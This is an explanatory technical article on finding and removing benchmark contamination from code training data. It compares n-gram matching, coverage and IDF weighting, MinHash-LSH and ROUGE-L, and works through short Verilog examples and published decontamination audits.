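# Detecting Benchmark Contamination in Code Training Data: N-gram Overlap, ROUGE-L Similarity and the Choice of Threshold

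## How benchmark problems get into code training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when a code model's training data contains the problems, solutions or tests later used to score the model, or close variants of them. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it handles new problems. To decontaminate the training data, developers compare it with the benchmark, usually by measuring how much text the two share, and remove items that score above a threshold. Choosing that threshold is difficult because short programs that do the same job tend to look alike even when nobody copied them.

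Benchmark leakage is still an open problem. Keung and Yu (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, call it a critical concern and propose a new detector that examines the code a model generates. A developer who has the training files can search them directly, and how hard this is depends on the type of file.

### What a code corpus contains

A code corpus starts with public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. For Codex, OpenAI's early code model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) gathered Python files from 54 million repositories and kept 159 GB after filtering. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2: The Next Generation*, 2024) built a much larger corpus for the open model StarCoder2. They took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch from an archive, split it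 into files, and removed near-duplicates, auto-generated code and other unwanted files, which left some 528 million files in 32 popular languages alone. They then added GitHub discussions, notebooks, documentation and 11 million Stack Overflow questions. Nobody can read a collection this large, and it may contain almost anything a programmer has posted online.

After training a base model on the corpus, developers often fine-tune it on a far smaller set of instruction-code pairs, each a plain-language request with code that fulfils it. In *VerilogEval*, Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) built such a set for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They collected short Verilog modules from GitHub and had GPT-3.5 write a description of each. The resulting set has 8,502 pairs and takes up about 11 MB. A single stray benchmark problem makes up a far larger share of this set than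 of a corpus of 528 million files.

### What a benchmark item contains

A code benchmark item has a prompt that states the task, a reference solution, and tests. The evaluator runs the model's program against the tests instead of comparing its text with the reference, because many different programs can be correct. Chen and colleagues found that the text-similarity scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Evaluators therefore stopped using text similarity to measure correctness, though decontamination still relies on it.

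HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 Python problems, each with a function signature, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 Python problems, 500 of them in the test set. Each MBPP problem has three tests, which the prompt shows to the model, and the median solution is only five lines long.

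The two standard benchmarks for Verilog are VerilogEval and RTLLM. VerilogEval has 156 problems with descriptions that people wrote or converted by hand. In a second version, GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions for the 143 problems where that worked. A typical problem asks for a module that reverses the order of eight bits, which takes a single assignment statement. VerilogEval designs average 16 lines, according to *RTL-BenchLS* (2026), a newer hardware benchmark. *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has larger circuits, with 30 designs that range from adders to a simplified processor and have a median of 52 lines and a maximum of 518. Each design has separate files for the description, the testbench (a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs) and the reference design. Version 2.0 has 50 designs, according to *HDLCoRe* (2025).

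The usual score on all of these is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes a problem's tests. The evaluator draws n samples per problem, counts the c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n all fail. With 20 samples of which 5 pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is about 0.81. The benchmark score is the average over problems, so each VerilogEval problem counts for 0.64 percentage points, and ten memorised solutions can add more than six points. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 764 more tests per problem. The extra tests catch subtly wrong programs, but they don't prevent this inflation because a memorised correct solution passes them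 all.

### The routes in

Benchmark problems get into training data most directly through copies of the benchmark itself. HumanEval is in a public GitHub repository, and programmers fork it (make their own copy of the repository) or vendor it (paste it into a larger project, such as an evaluation toolkit). In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for every HumanEval prompt. Each appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and the hits were often exact duplicates that pointed to forks.

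In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, and had experienced programmers check each suspected match by hand. All 40 problems of QuixBugs, a bug-fixing benchmark, were in the training data because it included someone's clone of the QuixBugs repository.

For HumanEval, though, they found only 3 leaked problems of 164, and for MBPP 4 of 974. These counts are low next to a median of 99 hits per prompt, but they cover only what remained after StarCoder's developers removed files that matched the two benchmarks. Matton and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Riddell and colleagues, which used plagiarism tools made for code, found 18.9% of HumanEval in The Stack, the collection from which StarCoder's data came. The tenfold gap between the HumanEval figures reflects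 prior cleaning and the definition of a match as much as it reflects contamination, so neither figure should be carried over to another corpus.

Benchmark problems can also enter training data through solutions posted online, even if nobody has copied the benchmark itself. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub already held more than ten repositories of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest site that had supplied problems to the APPS benchmark. Zhou and colleagues later traced leaked APPS problems to training repositories, 36 of which had "leetcode" in their names, after a popular site for interview practice. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder had a pass rate 4.9 times as high on the leaked APPS problems as on the rest. SWE-Bench similarly overlaps with training data because its tasks are real GitHub issues, which are also in the training corpus.

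VerilogEval solutions can enter training data through student homework. *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) describes the benchmark's 156 problems as adopted from questions and solutions on HDLBits, a public teaching site for Verilog, so a student who uploads finished HDLBits exercises is in effect uploading VerilogEval answers. The prompts are less exposed than the solutions because Liu and colleagues rewrote or regenerated the site's descriptions, many of which relied on diagrams. A filter that compares only prompts could therefore miss a student's file that contains the answer. The same homework can also contaminate an earlier set of 17 problems, used in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (2022), which also drew on HDLBits. RTLLM's designers wrote their reference designs by hand, but the circuits include adders and dividers, which are common on GitHub.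 MBPP is somewhere in between, because its crowdworkers wrote the problems themselves but could consult the internet.

A text filter is unlikely to detect a benchmark problem that has been translated into another language. *VHDL-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for VHDL, another hardware language, converts VerilogEval's reference solutions with a tool and adds problems from tutorials, for 202 problems in total. Other groups have translated HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages. A training file with one of these translations contains the logic of the original solution but shares little of its text.

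Contamination is hardest to control when it comes through synthetic data. Developers now generate much of their fine-tuning data by asking an existing model for problems and solutions, and if that model was trained on the benchmark, it can reproduce the benchmark's problems in new wording. Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a widely used set of 110,000 complex prompts with model-written answers, and found many prompts with the same meaning as HumanEval prompts. They leave open whether this is leakage, since the number of short, self-contained interview questions is limited and a set that large may cover most of them without copying any.

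VerilogEval's own fine-tuning set shows that the boundary between clean and contaminated data can be unclear. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions for the set's 8,502 pairs, using a prompt that included four VerilogEval descriptions as examples. The same model and prompt template also produced the machine-written half of the benchmark. This process does not put test problems into the training set, but a model fine-tuned on those pairs has been trained on descriptions in the same style as the test.

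Matton and colleagues point to another path, through a company's own service. Outside evaluators send benchmark prompts to a commercial model, the company samples its user traffic for later training, and the problems enter the training data, sometimes paraphrased. As evidence that such systems memorise, they report that one commercial model returned the exact reference solution when given HumanEval prompts cut so short that the task was ambiguous.

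### How common near-duplicates are

All of these routes depend on people copying code, which they did long before code models existed. A near-duplicate is a file or passage that differs from another only in small edits, such as changes to comments, names or formatting. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2019) counted near-duplicates in ten datasets that researchers were then using to train and test models. He reduced each file to its identifiers and literals (its names and constants) and compared files by Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. Two files counted as duplicates if they scored above 0.8 on the plain sets and above 0.7 when repeated tokens were counted separately.

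The duplicated share ranged from 4.7% of files in a small Java dataset to 68.7% in Concode, a set of single Java methods. The datasets' creators had already taken steps to remove exact copies, so these are duplicates that exact matching missed. Overlap between training and test sets also depends on how the data is split. In a large Java dataset, 24.1% of test files had a near-duplicate in the training set after a random split by file, compared with 8.9% when each project was kept whole on one side of the split.

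Allamanis also wrote down what duplicates do to a measured score. If d is the share of files that are surplus copies, the score one measures is

$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the score with each distinct file counted once and $\beta$ is the average score over the surplus copies. The larger d is, the more the second term dominates, and it flatters the model whenever the copied files also appeared in training. In a test of code completion on JavaScript, accuracy at predicting identifiers was 17.7% with such files in the test set and 8.6% without them.

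That study looked for duplicates within a single dataset. Once developers began to pre-train on one dataset and fine-tune on another, researchers needed to measure the overlap between the two. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Allamanis's tool, at the same thresholds, to compare five fine-tuning sets with CodeSearchNet, a common pre-training set of about 6.4 million snippets. In three of the fine-tuning sets, 22.8%, 15.0% and 13.8% of items had a near-duplicate in CodeSearchNet. In the other two, under 5% did.

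They then pre-trained pairs of models on about 129,000 snippets each. In each pair, one model's data included 29,000 snippets that overlapped with the fine-tuning sets, and the other's included none. After fine-tuning, they compared the two models on the overlapping test items only. The exposed model averaged higher on all four tasks, though with ordinary fine-tuning the gap was statistically significant on just two. With lighter methods that leave most of the model's parameters unchanged, it was significant on all four. Fine-tuning may partly overwrite what a model memorised earlier, but not reliably.

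Both studies date from a period when models were far smaller than today's, and their percentages describe particular datasets. They also skip very short files. Allamanis's tool ignores any file with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, so it would ignore VerilogEval's bit-reversal module.

### Deduplication and decontamination

It is tempting to think that removing duplicates from a corpus also removes the benchmark. Deduplication removes training items that match other training items; decontamination removes training items that match a benchmark. Suppose a corpus holds 99 copies of each HumanEval problem in separate files, 16,236 files in all. Perfect deduplication deletes 16,072 of them and keeps 164, which is one clean copy of every problem on the test. The corpus now has no duplicates and contains the entire benchmark. (The reverse can happen too: a corpus with no benchmark items in it may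 still be full of repeated files.)

Lozhkov and colleagues therefore remove duplicates and benchmark problems in separate steps. They first group similar files with MinHash-LSH, a hashing method that avoids comparing every pair, and keep one file per group, preferring those from popular repositories. They then delete files that contain HumanEval or MBPP descriptions or solutions, or text from three other benchmarks, ignoring differences in spacing when matching text. They did not run this second step on the documentation, Wikipedia, arXiv papers or a bundle of small math and coding datasets. In describing how they built the VerilogEval fine-tuning pairs, Liu and colleagues report deduplicating at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 but do not mention comparing the GitHub modules with the 156 test problems.

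Two quantities say how well a decontamination filter works. Precision is the share of removed items that were truly contaminated, and recall is the share of contaminated items that the filter removed:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{contaminated items removed}}{\text{all items removed}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{contaminated items removed}}{\text{all contaminated items}}$$

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 files has 10 contaminated ones, and a filter removes 20 files, 8 of them contaminated. The filter's precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The 12 clean files it deleted are false removals, and 2 contaminated files remain in the training data.

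Precision is easier to measure than recall because someone can read the pairs the filter flagged. Allamanis checked 200 flagged pairs and found that all were real duplicates. Zhou and colleagues, using a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 on pairs of adjacent tokens, confirmed only 1,950 of 6,691 flagged pairs as duplicates, a precision of about 29%. None of the 1,330 pairs their search flagged for one Java code-review benchmark were duplicates, while all seven flagged for HumanEval and MBPP were. The precision of a similarity threshold therefore depends on the method and the data. Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding the contaminated items the filter missed, which in Zhou and colleagues' search would be somewhere among 1.7 trillion pairs.

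## Finding matches with shared n-grams and MinHash

A file that copies a benchmark solution shares long runs of tokens with it, while programs written independently usually share only short ones. Most decontamination filters rely on this difference. They split each benchmark item into n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, and search for them in the training data. The search is fast because benchmarks are small. The n-grams from HumanEval's 164 problems fit easily in memory, so a program can check a corpus of any size against them in a single pass. It is harder to choose n and to decide how many n-grams a file must share before developers remove it.

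### The steps of an n-gram search

The search starts with normalisation, which removes differences that don't matter, such as letter case. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open pre-training dataset, describes a typical recipe in which the text is converted to a standard Unicode form, lowercased, split into tokens, stripped of common English words and cut into 13-grams. Dropping common words preserves most of the content of prose but can damage code, because lists of these words usually include "and", "or" and "not", which are the names of logic gates in Verilog. Without them, an AND gate and an OR gate on the same wires become the same text. A filter for code is safer if it drops comments and spacing but keeps keywords.

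Some developers normalise names as well. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes training data for a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Its filter removes comments and proofs and replaces each theorem's name with a placeholder, so a renamed copy of a theorem still matches.

The next step is to index the benchmark. The program turns each benchmark n-gram into a number, called a hash, and stores it with the name of the item it came from. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) uses a rolling hash, which is cheap to update as the window moves along the text. If the tokens are numbers $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and $B$ and $M$ are fixed constants, the hash of the n-gram starting at position $i$ is

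$$H_i = \left(t_i B^{n-1} + t_{i+1}B^{n-2} + \dots + t_{i+n-1}\right) \bmod M$$

and the next one follows from it by removing the oldest token and adding a new one:

$$H_{i+1} = \left(B\,(H_i - t_i B^{n-1}) + t_{i+n}\right) \bmod M$$

Updating a 13-gram therefore takes no more computation than updating a 5-gram. Before scanning, *MixtureVitae* also deletes index entries that match patterns for boilerplate and exam instructions, along with any that occur in the benchmark's own training split.

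The program then slides the same window through every training file, looks up each hash in the index and records the matches. Developers set a rule for how much a file must match to count as contaminated, and they usually delete contaminated files whole. *daVinci-Prover* also deletes every chunk and repeated copy made from the same example, because the text could otherwise stay in the training data under another entry.

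### The effect of n on a short module

The following Verilog module is a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs depending on the value of `sel`.

```verilog
module mux2(input a, input b, input sel, output out);
  assign out = sel ? b : a;
endmodule
```

If every keyword, name and symbol counts as one token, the module has 26 tokens, which gives 22 5-grams, 19 8-grams and 14 13-grams. Suppose this module is a benchmark solution and the training data contains two other small modules. One is a copy with the module renamed to `selector` and the output renamed to `y`. The other is an independently written three-input AND gate called `and3`. It has the same inputs and output as the benchmark solution, and computes its output with `assign out = sel & a & b;`.

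| Training file | Shared 5-grams | Shared 8-grams | Shared 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 22 of 22 | 19 of 19 | 14 of 14 |
| Renamed copy | 11 of 22 | 5 of 19 | 0 of 14 |
| Unrelated AND gate | 14 of 22 | 11 of 19 | 6 of 14 |

A search for 13-grams misses the renamed copy and flags the AND gate. The two new names change only three tokens, but they leave no unchanged run longer than 11 tokens. The AND gate shares a run of 18 tokens with the multiplexer, from the opening bracket of the port list (the list of inputs and outputs) to the word `sel`. Shorter n-grams find the renamed copy, but the AND gate has more matches at every n.

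Replacing the module name with a placeholder, as *daVinci-Prover* does for theorems, lengthens the copy's longest matching run to exactly 13 tokens, so the search finds it. But those tokens are the word `module`, the placeholder and most of the port list, which the AND gate also contains, so the search matches the AND gate too.

The multiplexer is a deliberately hard example because most of the module is its port list. In a 50-line design, logic makes up more of the text, and a copy with a few names changed will usually still share several 13-token runs with the original. But many VerilogEval problems are closer to the multiplexer than to a 50-line design.

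### One shared n-gram or a share of them

The simplest rule flags a file if it shares at least one n-gram with the benchmark. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 in 2020 popularized this any-hit rule with n = 13, a value many developers still use. The rule needs no threshold beyond n, and it catches a file that contains only part of a solution. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applied it to training documents at several values of n. The share of documents flagged differed between benchmarks, and the paper concludes that a reasonable n depends on how long the benchmark's items are.

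The main alternative is to measure coverage, the share of a benchmark item's n-grams that also occur in the training item. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of n-grams in a text $x$, the coverage of benchmark item $q$ by training file $d$ is

$$C_n(q,d)=\frac{|G_n(q)\cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(q)|}$$

Developers then remove files whose coverage exceeds a threshold. One generic phrase is no longer enough to remove a long file, but the score depends heavily on what developers count. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* compares a score based on matching n-grams with one based on the tokens inside them. Two separate 8-gram matches count as 2 on the first score and 16 on the second. A third score uses only the longest match. At n = 8, the renamed multiplexer shares 26% of the original's n-grams, but the matching stretches contain 73% of its tokens, and the longest stretch contains 42%. A threshold of 50% would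 remove the file under the token score and keep it under the other two, so developers who reuse another project's threshold also need to know its scoring rule.

Some scores allow for small edits. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), the developers of Meta's Llama 2 let a match continue past mismatched tokens, up to a limit they called a skip budget. With a budget of two, the renamed multiplexer matches the original in one stretch of 24 tokens, from the opening bracket to `endmodule`. ROUGE-L allows gaps of any length.

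A coverage score can also measure overlap with the whole corpus instead of one file. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large text collections, takes 50-character pieces of each test item and computes the share that appears anywhere in the corpus. It labels an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%. The matching pieces may come from different files, so if one file contains the multiplexer's port list and another contains its working line, the item can look dirty although no file contains the solution. This score can show how exposed a benchmark is, but a developer deciding which files to delete needs a score for each file.

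The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) describes a filter for HumanEval, MBPP and other benchmarks that marks a text as contaminated if it shares one 13-gram with a test item, or if the share of matching 7-grams exceeds a maximum. That share is the number of matches divided by the number of 7-grams in the shorter of the two texts. A short training snippet copied entirely from a longer benchmark item therefore scores 100%, whereas ordinary coverage would give it a low score. The developers also try to exempt 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training set. Most of their examples are strings of multiple-choice options. A similar exemption list for Verilog would have to include common port lists.

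### Weighting n-grams by rarity

An exemption list treats every n-gram as either common or not. A finer method gives each n-gram a weight that grows with its rarity. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency, or IDF, which in its common form is

$$w(g)=\log\frac{N}{N_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $N_g$ is the number that contain the n-gram $g$. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the shared n-grams divided by the total weight of all the n-grams in the benchmark item.

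Weighting reverses the ranking for the multiplexer. Six of its 22 5-grams include part of the expression `? b : a`, which defines what the circuit does. If these six are rarer and have weight 5, while the other 16 have weight 1, the total weight is 46. The renamed copy shares four of the heavy n-grams and seven of the light ones, so its score rises from 50% to 59% (27/46). The AND gate shares only 14 light ones, so its score falls from 64% to 30%. These weights are invented, and real ones depend on which documents are counted. Weights from English web text would be of little use because every line of Verilog is rare there.

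*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the largest recent audit to use such weights. The team adapted decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Decon indexes hashed n-grams from the benchmark items, looks for a match in each training document and extends the match token by token. Rare n-grams count for more in the final score, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. For benchmark questions, the team raised n to 8 from the tool's default of 5 to require a longer overlap, and it removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

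The team also splits each item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything. The split helps detect a kind of contamination that *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its own open models, describes as common, in which a training document reproduces the fields of a benchmark item exactly but with template text between them. A search for the whole item as one string would miss these documents.

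The K2-Horizon team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. At the time of the report, it had removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches, with two datasets still to finish. Even the most contaminated dataset had matches in only 0.026% of its documents. Two general-knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, accounted for about 85% of the matches.

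The code benchmarks had far fewer matches. HumanEval+ had 353 matches in 341 documents, about one per document. The version of MBPP with extra tests had 137 matches in only 24 documents, which suggests that some of those documents contained many of its problems. The JavaScript translation of HumanEval had 1,144 matches, while the Java translation had 2. Across all benchmarks, about 172,000 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most of what the team removed was close to an exact copy. These counts don't show how many edited copies scored below 0.85.

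None of the 18 benchmarks tests Verilog, so someone who fine-tunes a K2-Horizon model on Verilog and then tests it on VerilogEval can't rely on this cleaning and would have to search the released pre-training data again.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, used weighted 5-grams to audit the data behind a small model for cars and robots. They built their index from the benchmark questions and used it to retrieve similar training documents. They then scored each candidate pair as

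$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{question overlap} + 0.25 \times \text{answer overlap}$$

with both overlaps weighted by IDF. A pair counted as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and the team settled borderline cases with benchmark-specific rules and manual inspection.

With these numbers, a word-for-word copy of a question without its answer scores 0.75, just short of the automatic cut-off. The index contains only questions, so a file with just the solution, such as a student's HDLBits exercise, may never become a candidate. This may limit the benefit of the low threshold for answers, which otherwise looks useful for code because a solution in the training data is as harmful as a question.

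Yang and colleagues removed the contaminated problems from the test sets, in some cases after a separate search by meaning, and scored the model again without changing the training data. The score rose from 45.0 to 47.3 on MBPP, and rose or fell by less than two points on the other seven benchmarks. A developer who has already trained a model can still clean the test sets, although the remaining problems may be easier or harder than the ones removed.

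### Boilerplate and very short items

The any-hit rule is still used for code. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) presents a dataset of code from private companies and tests it by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on part of it. After deleting exact duplicates, Savenkov had 404,720 files. He then removed every file that shared even one run of 13 tokens with a solution from HumanEval or MBPP, including the benchmarks' translations into PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust.

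The rule removed 907 files, or 0.22%. Of these, 380 matched the PHP version of a single MBPP task, whose solution contains a common idiom for partitioning a list. The removals were concentrated in ten benchmark tasks. Only 57 files matched the Python versions of the benchmarks, though the dataset contains much less Python than PHP. Savenkov concludes from the kind of code that matched that most of the files were not copies, but he reports no manual measurement of precision. He says he removed the files anyway because he preferred recall to precision.

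Savenkov's conclusion is plausible because the code came from repositories that companies had never published, which were unlikely to contain benchmark solutions. When real copies are that rare, even a low rate of accidental matches will produce most of the hits. The same rule would have higher precision on public GitHub code, where each HumanEval prompt appears dozens of times. The mistakes also did little harm, since he lost about one file in 450.

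Accidental matches would probably be more frequent in Verilog. A typical clocked circuit with a reset contains the line `always @(posedge clk) begin if (reset) begin`, which is 12 tokens long, or 13 with the semicolon that ends the previous statement. The any-hit rule would flag every training file that shares this sequence with even one benchmark solution, whatever the circuit does.

Very short items cause a different problem, because a text with fewer than n tokens has no n-grams. The multiplexer's working line has nine tokens, so on its own it can't produce a 13-gram match. *daVinci-Prover* automatically counts a match between formal statements only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. This rule avoids false removals of generic statements, but a short benchmark problem may stay in the training data unless other evidence confirms the copy.

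Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) instead compare short texts whole. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* describes their benchmark, which tests whether a search model can find the right code for a Russian question about 1C, a business software platform with its own programming language. They checked the benchmark's 3,413 question-code pairs against their training data with the 13-gram rule. The rule flagged 121 of the 530 pairs (22.8%) that came from a catalogue of code snippets.

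Most of those flags look harmless. No complete pair of question and code appeared in the training data. In 46 cases the question matched exactly, but all 46 were titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array", which different people could easily have written. The other flags came from the code, and the paper attributes many of them to recurring boilerplate. Chesnokov and Mingazov also compared the model's ranking scores, which run from 0 to 1, and found 0.7356 on the flagged pairs and 0.7369 on the rest. If the flagged pairs had leaked, the model would be expected to score higher on them. A flag rate of 22.8% is therefore weak evidence of contamination when the items are this short.

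### Finding similar files with MinHash

An index works well when one side of the comparison is small. Deduplication compares a corpus with itself, and StarCoder2's 528 million files would make about 140 quadrillion pairs. MinHash-LSH estimates the Jaccard similarity of two files and avoids most of these comparisons by selecting only pairs likely to score high.

The program turns each file into its set of n-grams, hashes each n-gram and keeps the smallest value. If two files have Jaccard similarity $s$, the chance that they have the same smallest value is also $s$. This is because each n-gram found in either file is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the files' smallest values match when the n-gram with that hash is in both. The Jaccard similarity is the share of all n-grams found in either file that are in both.

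One such value is a crude estimate, so the program repeats the step with many hash functions and stores the results as a short list of numbers, the file's signature. It then divides the signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each. Two files become a candidate pair if their signatures match on every number in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by sorting files into buckets according to the contents of each band, without comparing the files directly.

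The chance that two files agree on a whole band is $s^r$, so the chance that they differ somewhere in it is $1-s^r$. They differ in all $b$ bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, which means that the chance of becoming a candidate pair is

$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

This function stays near zero for dissimilar files and then climbs steeply. The table compares 16 bands of 8 numbers with the setting in *Olmo 3*, which has 26 bands of 11.

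| Jaccard similarity | 16 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With MinHash, the probability that a pair becomes a candidate therefore rises gradually with its Jaccard similarity, without a sharp cutoff at the threshold. With 16 bands of 8 hash values each, the search misses almost 40% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 and returns some pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Developers can remove these false positives by computing the true similarity of each candidate pair, but this check can't recover the pairs that the search missed.

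For code, 0.7 was the usual threshold in 2024. StarCoder2's developers used it with 5-grams, and IBM chose the same value for its Granite code models. Recent practice varies. Savenkov's fine-tuning study removed only exact duplicates, so files that differed only by a comment both stayed in. The *Olmo 3* developers aimed for 0.8 on 5-grams, but for web text, not code. After hashing, they linked every pair of documents that shared a bucket and grouped the linked documents. A group can contain documents that are not alike, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. They therefore computed the true Jaccard similarities within each group of fewer than 500 documents and ran a stricter MinHash on the larger groups. This stage removed 24% of the documents that had survived exact deduplication. They ran it separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so near-duplicates in different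 parts could both survive.

### A short solution in a long file

Developers who already use MinHash to remove duplicates can add the benchmark to the corpus and run the same program, but it will miss contaminated files that contain much besides the solution. Suppose someone pastes the multiplexer, unchanged, into a file that then has 2,000 different 5-grams. The file contains all 22 of the multiplexer's 5-grams, so coverage is 100%. But the Jaccard similarity is only 22/2,000, or 1.1%, and the chance that MinHash would propose the pair with 16 bands of 8 hashes is practically zero.

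More generally, if a file contains a whole benchmark item, the Jaccard similarity between the two equals the size of the item's n-gram set divided by the size of the file's. The similarity reaches 0.8 only if the file's set is at most 1.25 times as large as the item's. For a 16-line VerilogEval solution, that allows about four extra lines of similar length, and the licence notice at the top of a file is often longer than four lines.

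Splitting files into separate modules or functions before hashing largely solves the size problem. Fine-tuning sets are often already split this way, like the short modules paired with descriptions in VerilogEval's training set. Jaccard similarity is a more reasonable measure for such data, but small edits to short code still lower it sharply. The renamed multiplexer and the original are the same length, yet they share only 11 of their 33 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.33. With 16 bands of 8 hashes, the chance that MinHash would select that pair as a candidate match is about 1 in 400.

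## How ROUGE-L scores two pieces of code

A 13-gram search misses the renamed multiplexer, although the copy keeps 23 of the original's 26 tokens in the same order. ROUGE-L avoids this problem by counting the tokens that two texts share in the same order, even when other tokens lie between them. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the score to grade machine-written summaries by comparing them with summaries written by people. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation.

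Some developers of code models still use ROUGE-L for grading as well as decontamination. *RTLCoder* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Verilog model, used ROUGE-L to find training samples that resembled benchmark problems. It also used ROUGE-L during training to give partial credit to generated code that failed a syntax check, based on the code's similarity to the reference.

### The longest common subsequence

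The L in ROUGE-L refers to the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the documentation of a widely used software package, compares "My name is John" with "Is your name John". Ignoring capitals, the LCS has two words, such as "name John". That is half of the four words in each sentence, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.5.

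A program finds the LCS by solving the problem for the beginnings of the two texts and extending the answer one token at a time. Let $L(i,j)$ be the length of the LCS of the first $i$ tokens of text $x$ and the first $j$ tokens of text $y$. Then

$$L(i,j)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i=0 \text{ or } j=0\\ L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if } x_i=y_j\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

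If the latest tokens from the two pieces of code are equal, they extend the longest match between the tokens before them. If they differ, at least one of them is not part of the match, so the program drops whichever token leaves the longer match when removed.

The table below applies this rule to the working lines of the multiplexer (rows) and the AND gate (columns), omitting the initial row and column of zeros.

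| | `assign` | `out` | `=` | `sel` | `&` | `a` | `&` | `b` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assign` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `out` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `=` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `sel` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `?` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `b` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| `:` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
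| `a` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `;` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom right cell gives an LCS of 6. The subsequence is `assign out = sel`, then either `a` or `b`, then the semicolon. It can't include both `a` and `b`, because they appear in opposite orders in the two lines.

### From the LCS to a score

Lin turned the LCS into two fractions. If the training text has $m$ tokens, the benchmark text has $n$ and their LCS has length $L$, then

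$$P=\frac{L}{m},\qquad R=\frac{L}{n}$$

These fractions are usually called precision and recall, but they are shares of the tokens in one pair of texts and have nothing to do with the precision and recall of a filter. ROUGE-L combines them in a weighted average, where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to $R$:

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

Substituting the two fractions gives

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,L^2/(mn)}{L\,(m+\beta^2 n)/(mn)}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,L}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

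This is the formula that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeV*, used to decontaminate the training data of another family of Verilog models. They computed it for each training module against every benchmark solution and kept the highest value. Like Liu, Fang and colleagues, they set $\beta=1$, which reduces the score to

$$F=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The two working lines therefore score 12/18, or 0.67. For the complete modules, the AND gate shares 22 of 26 tokens with the multiplexer and scores 0.85, and the renamed copy shares 23 and scores 0.88. ROUGE-L ranks the copy above the AND gate, which unweighted 5-grams did not, but by only one token. The usual filter for Verilog, which removes everything above 0.5, would delete both.

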